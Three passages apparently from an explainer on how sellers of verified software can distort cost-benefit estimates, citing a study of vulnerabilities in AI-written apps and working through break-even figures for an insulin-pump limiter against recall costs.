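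An estimate that doesn't name a specification isn't worth checking further, because nobody can work out which losses the proof prevents. The choice of rival product can distort an estimate just as badly. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 public applications written almost entirely by AI and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. A seller could use that figure to make any verified tool look good. But the researchers also found that better instructions and security-hardened agents reduced the number of vulnerabilities, and a careful competitor would use both.

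Leaving out upkeep lowers the insulin limiter's break-even point from 250,000 devices to about 167,000. The 2025 recall covered 174,013 devices, so at that scale the omission makes a losing product look profitable. Counting the cost of Insulet's 2026 recalls as savings would be a larger mistake. Those recalls cost the company $36.7 million in the first half of the year, or $211 for each device in the 2025 recall. If a seller claimed all of that as loss avoided, the limiter would seem to break even at about 15,000 devices, but the 2026 recalls involved torn tubing, which a limiter cannot repair.

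Counting the patient's $20 of the benefit as the insurer's gives 93,750 devices, the same number as under a law that makes the seller pay. Without such a law, the insurer has no financial reason to pay for the patient's part of the benefit.
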